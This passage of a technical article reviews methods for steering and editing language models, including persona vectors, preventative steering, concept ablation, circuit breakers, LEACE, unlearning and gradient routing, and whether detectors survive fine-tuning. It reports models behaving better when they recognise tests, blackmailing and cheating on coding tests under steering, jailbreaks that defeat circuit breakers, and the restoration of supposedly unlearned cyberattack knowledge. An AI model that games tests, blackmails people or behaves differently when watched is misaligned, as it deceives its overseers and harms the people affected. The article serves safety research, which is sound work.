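The researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the activations and repeated the tests. The model was much less likely to mention that it was being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on longer auditing conversations and on honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model an apparent chance to misbehave. *Transformer* notes that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did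 no better.

The rise suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But the vector may also have impaired its judgement in other ways, and the Google DeepMind team considers telling these explanations apart a core difficulty. If random vectors of the same length caused a similar rise, evaluation awareness would be a poor explanation. The 8 percent also does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the steering only partly removed the awareness and the scenarios were artificial.

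Steering doesn't have to be as reliable for this kind of test as for long-term control, because a vector that works in only some runs can still reveal a problem. Preventing the problem requires a vector that works in nearly every conversation. But if steering reveals nothing, the model may still be recognising the test in a way that the vector does not affect.

In 2026 Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for 171 emotions, derived from short stories about characters who felt them. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail and cheating on coding tasks more common in tests, while strengthening "calm" made them less common. Some of the extra cheating came with composed, methodical reasoning and no emotional language. A judge that checked the text only for signs of desperation would have wrongly marked the steering as a failure.

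### Whether a model notices the steering

If a model can detect that someone has altered its activations, its answers may partly result from detecting the change. Steering meant to reduce evaluation awareness could then give the model a new cue that it is being tested.

The evidence that models can notice concepts injected into their activations is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic added concept vectors to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept in only about 20 percent of trials, even at the most favourable layer and strength. The models rarely reported an injected thought when there was none. Such a test also needs unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", because steering might make a model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

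A model may also counteract steering without reporting it. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites steering recovery in Llama-3.3-70B, where the model returns to the original task partway through a steered answer. The essay argues that developers who rely on steering should prepare for it to fail, and calls for better experiments on larger models. Recovery could be compatible with the finding that larger models are more steerable, since a model might follow a vector at first and correct itself later. The 512-concept tests would probably miss this, because a 20-word answer is often too short to include a correction.

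## Training the change into the model's weights

A lasting change has to be in the weights, because run-time steering works only while someone keeps applying it. The model returns to its old behaviour if a software update removes the steering code, and anyone who holds the weights can run them without steering.

A developer can write some operations into the weights without any training. The attention and MLP parts of each layer use a final matrix W to write to the residual stream. Replacing every such matrix, including the one that produces the starting vectors, with

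W − vvᵀW

stops the model from writing along a concept vector v of length 1. If v is (1, 0) and a layer would have added (2, 1), it now adds (0, 1). This has the same effect as ablating v at every layer, so it also has the same weaknesses if v is a poor vector.

Training is often more effective than a vector computed from examples, but it can also teach a model things nobody intended. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two methods on the 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Computed vectors raised the steering score above zero for 76 to 132 concepts, whereas LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, did so for 446.

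### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, partly to predict and prevent such unintended changes. A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. It is calculated from the difference between a model's answers under opposing prompts, as described earlier. A second model first discards answers that do not fit their prompt, as Grant, Gillioz and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026).

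Models can represent such traits long before anyone fine-tunes them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a vector for "evil" changed an OLMo model's answers after 12.6 billion tokens of initial training. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a trait that the model already represents.

To predict whether a dataset will do this, Chen and colleagues compared its answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

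projection difference = average of (h_data − h_own) · v

Here h_data is the average activation over a training answer, h_own is the average over the model's own answer, and v has length 1. Suppose three training answers have sycophancy readings of 5, 6 and 4, and the model's own answers have readings of 1, 2 and 4. The differences are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. The third training answer has a fairly high reading, but the model would have answered in much the same way, so training on it should change little.

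Datasets with larger projection differences tended to change the trait more. A developer can also use the measure to screen individual examples. Chen and colleagues used it to find problematic examples that a language model judge had missed. However, the model must write a new answer to every prompt, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. The method also covers only traits for which the developer has a vector.

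Even good training data can have side effects. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. They expected this to make the model more willing to state things it was unsure of, because new facts and invented ones are both unfamiliar to it. Filtering out the facts isn't an option, because the purpose of the training is to teach them.

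### Supplying the trait during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + εv

The strength ε is positive, so the vector steers the model towards the unwanted trait. The developer removes the vector when training ends. The idea is that the weights do not have to learn the trait if the vector already supplies it.

Suppose the model's normal reading for a trait is 1, and it would need a reading of 5 to reproduce the training answers. If training changed only this reading and matched the data exactly, the results would be:

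| During training | Reading at the start | Change learned by the weights | Reading after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| **Add 4v** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Add 6v** | 7 | −2 | −1 |
| **Subtract 4v** | −3 | +8 | 9 |

Subtracting the trait during training makes the final model worse, because training adjusts the weights to compensate for the subtraction. Adding too much of the trait during training leaves the model with less of it than it had before training.

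Grant and colleagues found both parts of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of malicious advice. Without steering, training pushed the activations towards "evil". With a strength of 2, it pushed them the other way, and after training the model's own reading for "evil" was lower than before. A judge rated its answers to new questions from 0 to 100 for evil:

| Steering strength during training | Evil score afterwards |
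|---|---|
| **0** | 91.7 |
| **1** | 63.3 |
| **2** | 33.3 |
| **9** | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98 percent of the trait, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to protect the model. But the push along the persona vector explains only part of the protection. When the researchers removed the part of the training signal along that vector, the protection weakened but did not disappear.

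Strong steering can also stop a model from learning what the developer wants it to. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and treated capitalisation as a harmless skill. Without steering, 99.4 percent of the trained model's text was in capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8 percent. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all of the evil but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

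The experiment with new facts had a better outcome. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6 to 93 percent but also increased hallucination. Chen and Arditi then looked for the strength at which each kind of steering returned hallucination to its original level:

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning without steering** | 93% | Reference |
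| **Run-time steering afterwards** | 37% | Substantially worse |
| **Preventative steering** | 79% | Largely unchanged |

When the training data was harmless, preventative steering also barely lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge across many subjects.

A good exam score does not rule out other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the strength. At the highest strength, they found:

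| Model | Sycophancy after training on sycophantic answers | Hallucination after training on hallucinated answers | Successful attacks after hallucination training, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100 percent. The hallucination vector therefore affected refusals of harmful requests far more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and much of it may have offset the training data, which had made the models less likely to refuse. But on the same test, the sycophancy vector raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. On the larger Qwen model, sycophancy steering did not change the result of that test, but compliance with unsafe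 requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 percent.

Chen and Arditi steered every layer instead of one, and they used true facts rather than hallucinated answers. Either difference could explain why they got much better results against hallucination than Tang and colleagues did.

### Blocking the concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept from the activations during training instead of adding it:

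h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together represent the concept. If there is only one direction, the operation is ordinary ablation. The operation also removes the part of the training signal along these directions, so training cannot reduce the model's errors by using them. The developer stops the ablation when training ends.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) describes how to find the directions to block. The developer fine-tunes the model once without protection, compares its activations before and after, and extracts the main directions of change. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then restarts fine-tuning from the original model with those directions blocked. This method can reveal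 a side effect that nobody predicted, but it requires a preliminary training run and depends on interpreting the directions correctly.

One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises experiments by Drake and Eberstadt that blocked one persona direction throughout training:

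| Training | Misaligned answers without blocking | With the persona direction blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **LoRA** | 4.75% | 1.6% |
| **All weights, 32-billion-parameter model** | 21.4% | 9.8% |

In the LoRA run, blocking a random direction left 4.4 percent of answers misaligned. The model still learned the coding task when the persona direction was blocked. In another full fine-tuning run, steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 percent, as expected from the simple calculation for subtracting 4v. These figures do not include a test of general ability such as MMLU.

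Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering and concept ablation in nine experiments, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one experiment, the training data gave reckless advice in French about extreme sports, and the aim was to teach the model French without making it harmful in general. On average, preventative steering was better than concept ablation at balancing learning the wanted trait with avoiding the unwanted one. However, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers had changed how concept ablation finds its directions.

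Their own method replaces the steering vector with a LoRA adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter during fine-tuning, keep its weights fixed, then discard it. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the wanted ones.

A similar method, inoculation prompting, uses an instruction instead. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the training data shows a model cheating on software tests, and the training prompts ask it to cheat. The trained model does not learn to cheat when nobody asks. But Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers. In some cases, a prompt such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" brought back the misbehaviour. They found far fewer triggers with the basic adapter. Any method that changes what a model learns needs a search for hidden triggers, since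 ordinary test questions may not contain them.

### Redirecting harmful representations

Preventative steering and concept ablation limit what a model learns from new data. Representation rerouting changes how a model processes harmful requests it can already answer. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a form of "circuit breaker".

Training compares the new model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. A simplified version of the loss is

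loss = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + b × ‖h_new − h_old‖

The first term applies to harmful examples, and the second to harmless ones. The numbers a and b set the terms' relative importance, which changes during training. Suppose the original activation for a harmful example is (3, 4). At the start of training, the new activation is the same as the original, so the cosine is 1. Moving it to (−4, 3) reduces the cosine to 0, so the later layers receive an activation at a right angle to the one they would normally use. Moving the activation for a harmless example by 1, from (4, −3) to (4, −2), adds a penalty of b × 1.

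The loss does not specify what the model should write, so the answer to a harmful request may be a refusal or broken text. The approach aims to stop harmful answers however the request is phrased. Early results against jailbreaks were strong, but later testers bypassed the defence with attacks designed against it and with conversations that approached a forbidden subject gradually. Moving an activation does not delete the knowledge in the weights, and the change covers only requests that the model represents similarly to the harmful examples.

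### Erasing a concept with LEACE

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, provides a mathematical guarantee that linear detectors cannot find a concept in the edited activations. It uses a formula instead of training. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

h′ = h − a(w · (h − μ))

where μ is the average of all the activations and a is the difference between the two groups' averages. The vector w is

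w = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.

For the four harmful and harmless requests in the earlier example, with a scaled to (1, 0), w is (1, −0.5) and μ is (2.5, 2). The table compares LEACE with ordinary ablation along (1, 0):

| Request | Original | After ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
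| **Harmful** | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| **Harmless** | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| **Harmless** | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |

Both methods make the two groups identical here, but LEACE changes the activations less. Its average squared change is 2.5, compared with 9 for ablation.

When two groups have the same average activation, provably no linear detector can achieve a lower loss than one that always gives the same probability. This holds for logistic regression's loss and many other standard losses. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared change.

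The guarantee does not cover nonlinear detectors. Suppose harmful texts have readings of −2 and 2 along some direction, and harmless ones have readings of −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, but squaring the readings gives 4 for every harmful text and 1 for every harmless one. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use this difference. They could also recompute the concept from other clues in the text. The averages are certain to match only on the data used to compute the edit.

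Making a concept unreadable is also a different aim from changing what a model does. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that, of the directions tested, ablating the one that best separated the groups was the least effective. LEACE may also need an extra step when the model runs, and someone with the weights could delete that step.

### Why unlearning may only hide knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually judge them by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's second neuron study found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

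新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes tests of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the full text of each answer. In this test, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

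The unlearning methods had hidden the answers in two main ways. In some models, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, cybersecurity text acted like a trigger that disrupted later processing. In others, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppressed it.

The researchers could undo some of this with small changes:

- In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity moved some suppressed answers back to first place.
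- In models trained with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, because resetting a few neurons could hardly have taught the models new facts about hacking. For the other 9 models, a low ranking could mean that the knowledge was gone or that this test could not detect it.

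In a controlled Microsoft study, researchers also recovered supposedly forgotten information by changing the questions and using strategic prompts, as Hughes (2026) reports in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. They succeeded in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

*ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether a model can still use associations with a person or thing when the question does not name it. After three kinds of unlearning, a Qwen model still answered 58 to 69 percent of these questions correctly. A Llama model appeared to forget more, scoring 35 to 40 percent, but it was also severely damaged, with its perplexity on a check of general ability rising from 4.7 to between 27 and 82.

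*Compared to What?* (2026) compares tests of unlearning on models known to have a fact, to lack it, or to have it but suppress it. The tests that look inside the model gave conflicting results when applied to real unlearning methods, so a developer should use several tests and also try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. In a 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts. Accuracy on other removed facts, which the models could not have inferred from the training examples, recovered to 88 percent of its original level.

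Hiding knowledge can still protect a chatbot that people can reach only through a company's website, but it is much less effective once someone can alter the model.

### Deciding where a model learns something

Knowledge would be easier to remove if it were all in one known part of the model. Gradient routing tries to arrange this during training. Normally, every example can change every weight. With gradient routing, the update to weight i becomes

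change in weight i = −η × mᵢ × gᵢ

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient (how much the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly), and mᵢ is a mask that depends on the example. For text about dangerous viruses, a developer might set the mask to 1 for the weights in a separate module and 0 for all others. After training, the developer can delete the module.

The method lets the model learn the capability, since penalising the model for it might only teach the model to conceal it. *Gradient Routing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the strategy: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." In early experiments with incomplete labels, gradient routing removed capabilities more robustly than leaving the labelled examples out of training.

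Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version with several modules that a provider can switch on or off. A trusted biology laboratory could use the virology module while the public used the model without it. Training a separate model for each group of users, with a different subject filtered out of its data, costs far more. The researchers found evidence that one modular model could approximate several such models. According to the paper's Alignment Forum version, this held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

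A developer has to choose the subjects before the main training begins. The method suits knowledge from a recognisable set of texts, such as virology papers, but it is less clear how it would isolate dishonesty, which can appear in text on any subject. The provider also has to keep restricted modules out of any weights it releases.

Guide Labs, an AI company, took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a model designed to have readable concepts from the start. The model generates text by diffusion: it begins with blank positions and fills them in over several steps. Before it chooses words, its activations pass through a concept module. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, explains that the score for each possible word is a linear function of the concepts' strengths. In simplified form,

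score for a word = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

where each c is a concept's strength and each u is that concept's effect on the word. If "tenancy law" has a strength of 3 and an effect of 2 on the word "landlord", it adds 6 to that word's score. Setting its strength to zero removes those 6 points.

The published results come from Guide Labs itself. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and claims in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model performs within range of others trained on two to seven times as much data. Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and reduced the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

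The overall score of 0.997 is the harmonic mean of those two averages. It can miss failures that AxBench would count, because AxBench combines the scores for each answer. If half the answers scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, although every answer had failed. Nguyen also gives no results for other steering methods or written instructions on the same prompts.

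A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts did not cause its decisions. The steering results show that the concepts can affect the output, but not that the labels capture everything that affects it. The results also do not explain what the model computes before the concept module.

Steerling-8B also relies on changes at run time. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs describes identifying the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them while the model generates text. The concept module is a permanent part of the model, but someone with the weights could run the model without the suppression.

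### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how early the developer can intervene and whether the aim is to prevent a trait, change an existing behaviour or remove knowledge. The developer should always test the weights exactly as users will receive them, without any vector, prompt or adapter used only during training. They should compare the results with those from the original model and from a model trained on the same data without the method. They also have to repeat the tests after any later training.

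| Situation | Method to consider | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data may teach a known trait | Screen the data with a persona vector | A model trained on the remaining data shows less of the trait than one trained after removing the same number of random examples |
| The data is useful but has a known side effect | Preventative steering | The model learns the task without the trait, and still refuses harmful requests on several safety tests |
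| The side effect appears only after a trial run | Concept ablation fine-tuning | Blocking the chosen directions works better than blocking random ones, and does not prevent the model from learning the task |
| An existing model answers harmful requests | Representation rerouting | New attacks fail, including gradual ones, while harmless requests on similar subjects still work |
| Linear detectors must not find a concept at one layer | LEACE | Linear detectors fail on new data, and tests with nonlinear detectors and the model's behaviour show what remains |
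| An existing model has dangerous knowledge | Unlearning | The knowledge stays inaccessible after rephrased questions, changes to the activations and fine-tuning on related facts |
| A new model will learn a dangerous subject | Gradient routing | With the module deleted, the model is no better at the subject, or at relearning it, than a model trained without that data |
| A new model needs adjustable concepts | A built-in concept module | Changing a concept has the intended effect on new prompts, and works better than a written instruction |

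## Whether control lasts through long conversations, further training and new models

To pass three of the four tests of long-term control, a concept vector must keep working late in a conversation, after further training and in successor models. Researchers have measured in some detail how fine-tuning affects detectors, but they know less about how well steering lasts. Much of the evidence on long conversations comes from simulated users.

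### Long conversations

A chatbot's usual character is one of many that the underlying model can imitate. *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model moves away from that character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a jester, an editor and a ghost. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the role-played answers from the average for ordinary assistant answers. A high reading along the resulting vector means the model's activations resemble those of its usual answers.

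Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. Readings stayed in the normal range in conversations about coding or writing but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

The reading depended mostly on the user's latest message. Its text predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reading for the next answer, but only 10 percent of the variation in how much the reading changed from one answer to the next. Drift is therefore more a response to what the user keeps bringing up than a gradual loss of character, and it can reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked for ordinary explanations,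 and the reading returned to normal. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

A low reading is a warning sign but doesn't prove harm. In a test that combined 2,750 role-play openings with harmful follow-up questions, distance from the assistant character had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers, which accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The model was about equally far from the assistant character when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

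To limit the drift, the researchers used capping, which here keeps the reading from falling below a set level. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful answers to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Without capping, however, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. A 60 percent reduction from a success rate of 80 percent, for example, would still leave 32 percent. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

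Each of those jailbreaks was a single prompt and question. The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed a conversation with capping. In one, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen had told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and with capping it recognised the distress. The replays reused the user's original messages, although a real person would have reacted to the different answers.

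This is limited evidence for long-term control. Fifteen turns is short compared with the work of an AI agent that runs for hours, and none of the three models used step-by-step reasoning. The vector's meaning may also change. Lampinen and colleagues found that readings for factual and non-factual answers could swap during a conversation, so a falling reading might mean that the vector no longer measures the assistant character. But capping improved the answers, which suggests that the vector still had its intended effect in the cases studied.

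### When a concept's direction turns

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may also change the direction that represents a concept. Suppose the old vector is (1, 0) and the new direction is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. A text that expresses the concept at strength 6 now has the activation (3, 5.2). The old detector's score is only 3, half the concept's strength, so it misses the text if its threshold is 4.

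Steering with the old vector pushes the activation too weakly along the new direction and also pushes it sideways. A push of 8 adds (8, 0) to the activation, but only 8 × 0.5 = 4 of this is along the new direction. The remainder, (6, −3.5), is a sideways push of length 6.9 that may affect other concepts. Doubling the strength restores the intended push of 8 but also doubles the sideways push to 13.9.

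For other angles, the cosine gives the share that remains and the sine gives the sideways part:

| Turn | Signal the old detector reads | Push of 8, along the new direction | Push of 8, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17°** | 96% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| **35°** | 82% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| **60°** | 50% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| **90°** | 0% | 0 | 8.0 |

If a concept's direction in the model rotates by 35 degrees, a detector using the old vector keeps most of its signal, but steering with that vector also pushes the model in a perpendicular direction, by more than half the length of the full push. A developer therefore can't conclude from a working detector that steering with the same vector is still safe.

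### How much detectors lose after fine-tuning

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* provides the most direct measurements. It trains detectors for harmful requests on four base models, which have not yet had any chatbot training, and applies them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor is the developer's chat model. The other is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. The AUROC scores on unfamiliar types of prompt were:

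| Base model | Old detector on the base model | Successor | Turn | Old detector on the successor | New detector on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
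| | | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old detectors did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and sometimes better. On prompts from other sources, their scores changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. But detectors trained on the successors always did better than the old ones, by 0.006 to 0.033.

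On the distilled models, the old detectors kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that a new detector could find, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles alone. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the detectors do not use. For example, if the difference between the group averages changes from (3, 0) to (3, 1.7), its direction turns by about 30 degrees, but a detector that uses only the first entry still measures a gap of 3. A new detector could also use the second entry, but it would gain little if that entry varies a lot for other reasons.

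How far a direction turned did not predict how much the detector's accuracy changed. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts under distillation. A large turn is therefore a poor reason to replace a detector, and developers learn more by testing the detector.

The detectors' thresholds held up less well than their rankings of prompts. On the distilled models, the detectors at their original thresholds wrongly flagged 38 to 68 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, up from 29 to 42 percent on the base models. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same when every score rises, even though more harmless prompts then cross a fixed threshold.

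The evidence on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is much weaker. In a preliminary run, the available models trained this way from the same bases had activations almost identical to those of the base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998, so they could not be used to test whether a detector still works after a model changes. Companies may use much heavier reinforcement learning on their own models, and these results do not show whether detectors would still work after it.

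A concept can also change while the activation as a whole stays similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.997 between activations before and after fine-tuning on a language task, with the largest changes in the last of the three layers measured. If the second entry of an activation represents a concept, a change from (100, 3) to (100, −3) reverses that concept, even though the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Researchers therefore need to measure the concept itself as well as the whole activation.

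A detector can lose accuracy even if the model's weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studies methods that adapt a model by training a prompt or prefix for it. A detector trained with the original prompt had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 across layers with that prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 with the trained prompts or prefixes. Padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount. An old detector may therefore fail just because the input is longer, and a developer should test for this before concluding that the model represents the concept differently.

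Training a model against its own detector can make the detector unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found. Developers should therefore reserve some detectors for testing only.

### Whether fine-tuning reuses neurons

Old detectors are more likely to keep working if fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from the model's initial training. They studied models deliberately trained to have problems, including hidden triggers and emergent misalignment, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base version. Earlier research also found reuse. In one study that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes, researchers traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property. After fine-tuning,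 the same components did this job more strongly.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) appears to contradict this. It selects the 200 neurons most important for a task in a base model and again in its chat version. In two small models, only 8 to 29 percent of the neurons were selected in both versions. For refusing harmful requests, the overlap was 8.5 percent in a Llama model and 14 percent in a Qwen model. The important neurons remained concentrated in the same layers.

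Both findings could be true. A neuron may keep its function while the model relies on it more or less than before, which would change its rank. A list of the top 200 exaggerates small changes, because a neuron that falls from 190th to 210th place disappears from it. The studies also cover different kinds of training. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually strong traces in a model's activations, so results from Shone and Dunlap's test models may not hold for ordinary chat training.

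This matters most to developers whose controls depend on particular neurons. A list of refusal neurons from the base model would miss most of the important ones in these two chat models, but a detector that uses the whole activation might still work.

### Protecting a trained behaviour from later fine-tuning

Developers also want behaviour they have trained into the weights to last. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by choosing which neurons to train. They define a neuron more broadly than Shone and Dunlap do, as one row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. They estimated how much a layer's output would change without each neuron, and selected the neurons that mattered for every harmful request in a set.

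Turning off these "safety neurons", about 0.5 percent of the total, raised the average rate of harmful answers in Llama2-7B-Chat from 4 to 87 percent. Turning off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6 percent. General ability fell slightly in both cases.

The researchers then trained only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. This reduced a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 36 percent to zero, but the rate rose to 72 percent after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

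Zhao and colleagues suspected that mathematics training alters neurons that handle both safety and ordinary language. Their second method therefore trains only safety neurons that are not also important for processing Wikipedia text. The results for direct harmful requests were:

| Model | Llama2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Original, before mathematics training** | 0% | 36% |
| **After mathematics training, no protection** | 41% | 79% |
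| **After mathematics training, all safety neurons trained first** | 38% | 72% |
| **After mathematics training, only separate safety neurons trained first** | 26% | 41% |

The models improved at mathematics by about the same amount with and without protection. The second method did better, but Llama still went from answering none of the harmful requests to about a quarter of them. Zhao and colleagues say there were too few separate safety neurons to prevent this entirely.

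The study used only one harmless dataset for the later training, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately trained the safeguards away. It also identified harmful answers by keywords, which can misclassify answers. Safety neurons for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30 percent, so a developer who tests only in English may miss failures in Thai or Vietnamese.

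Later training can also bring out behaviour that did not show before. Hahm and colleagues studied fictional characters with two habits each. When they fine-tuned two models on one of each character's habits, the other habit appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a similar habit that the documents about the characters did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the character's other habit appeared in at most 10 percent.

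The links could also form chains. The researchers added documents that paired Ducky's habit of discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After Qwen was fine-tuned on the rubber-duck style alone, it recommended whisky in 64 percent of answers to the test questions. A developer therefore cannot assume that one customer's fine-tuned model is safe just because another customer's model passed its tests.

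### Moving a vector to a new model

Whether a vector from an old model works in a new one depends largely on whether the two models share a base model. The measurements above show that detectors from a base model often still work in its chat version. Vectors can also transfer from a chat model to its base model. *The Assistant Axis* took the assistant vector from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer their base models. The steered base models more often continued "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant.

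The 2024 report *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* similarly found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model usually worked on its chat version. They failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. For a Mistral model, updating the old SAE took 5 million tokens of further training, compared with 800 million to train the original.

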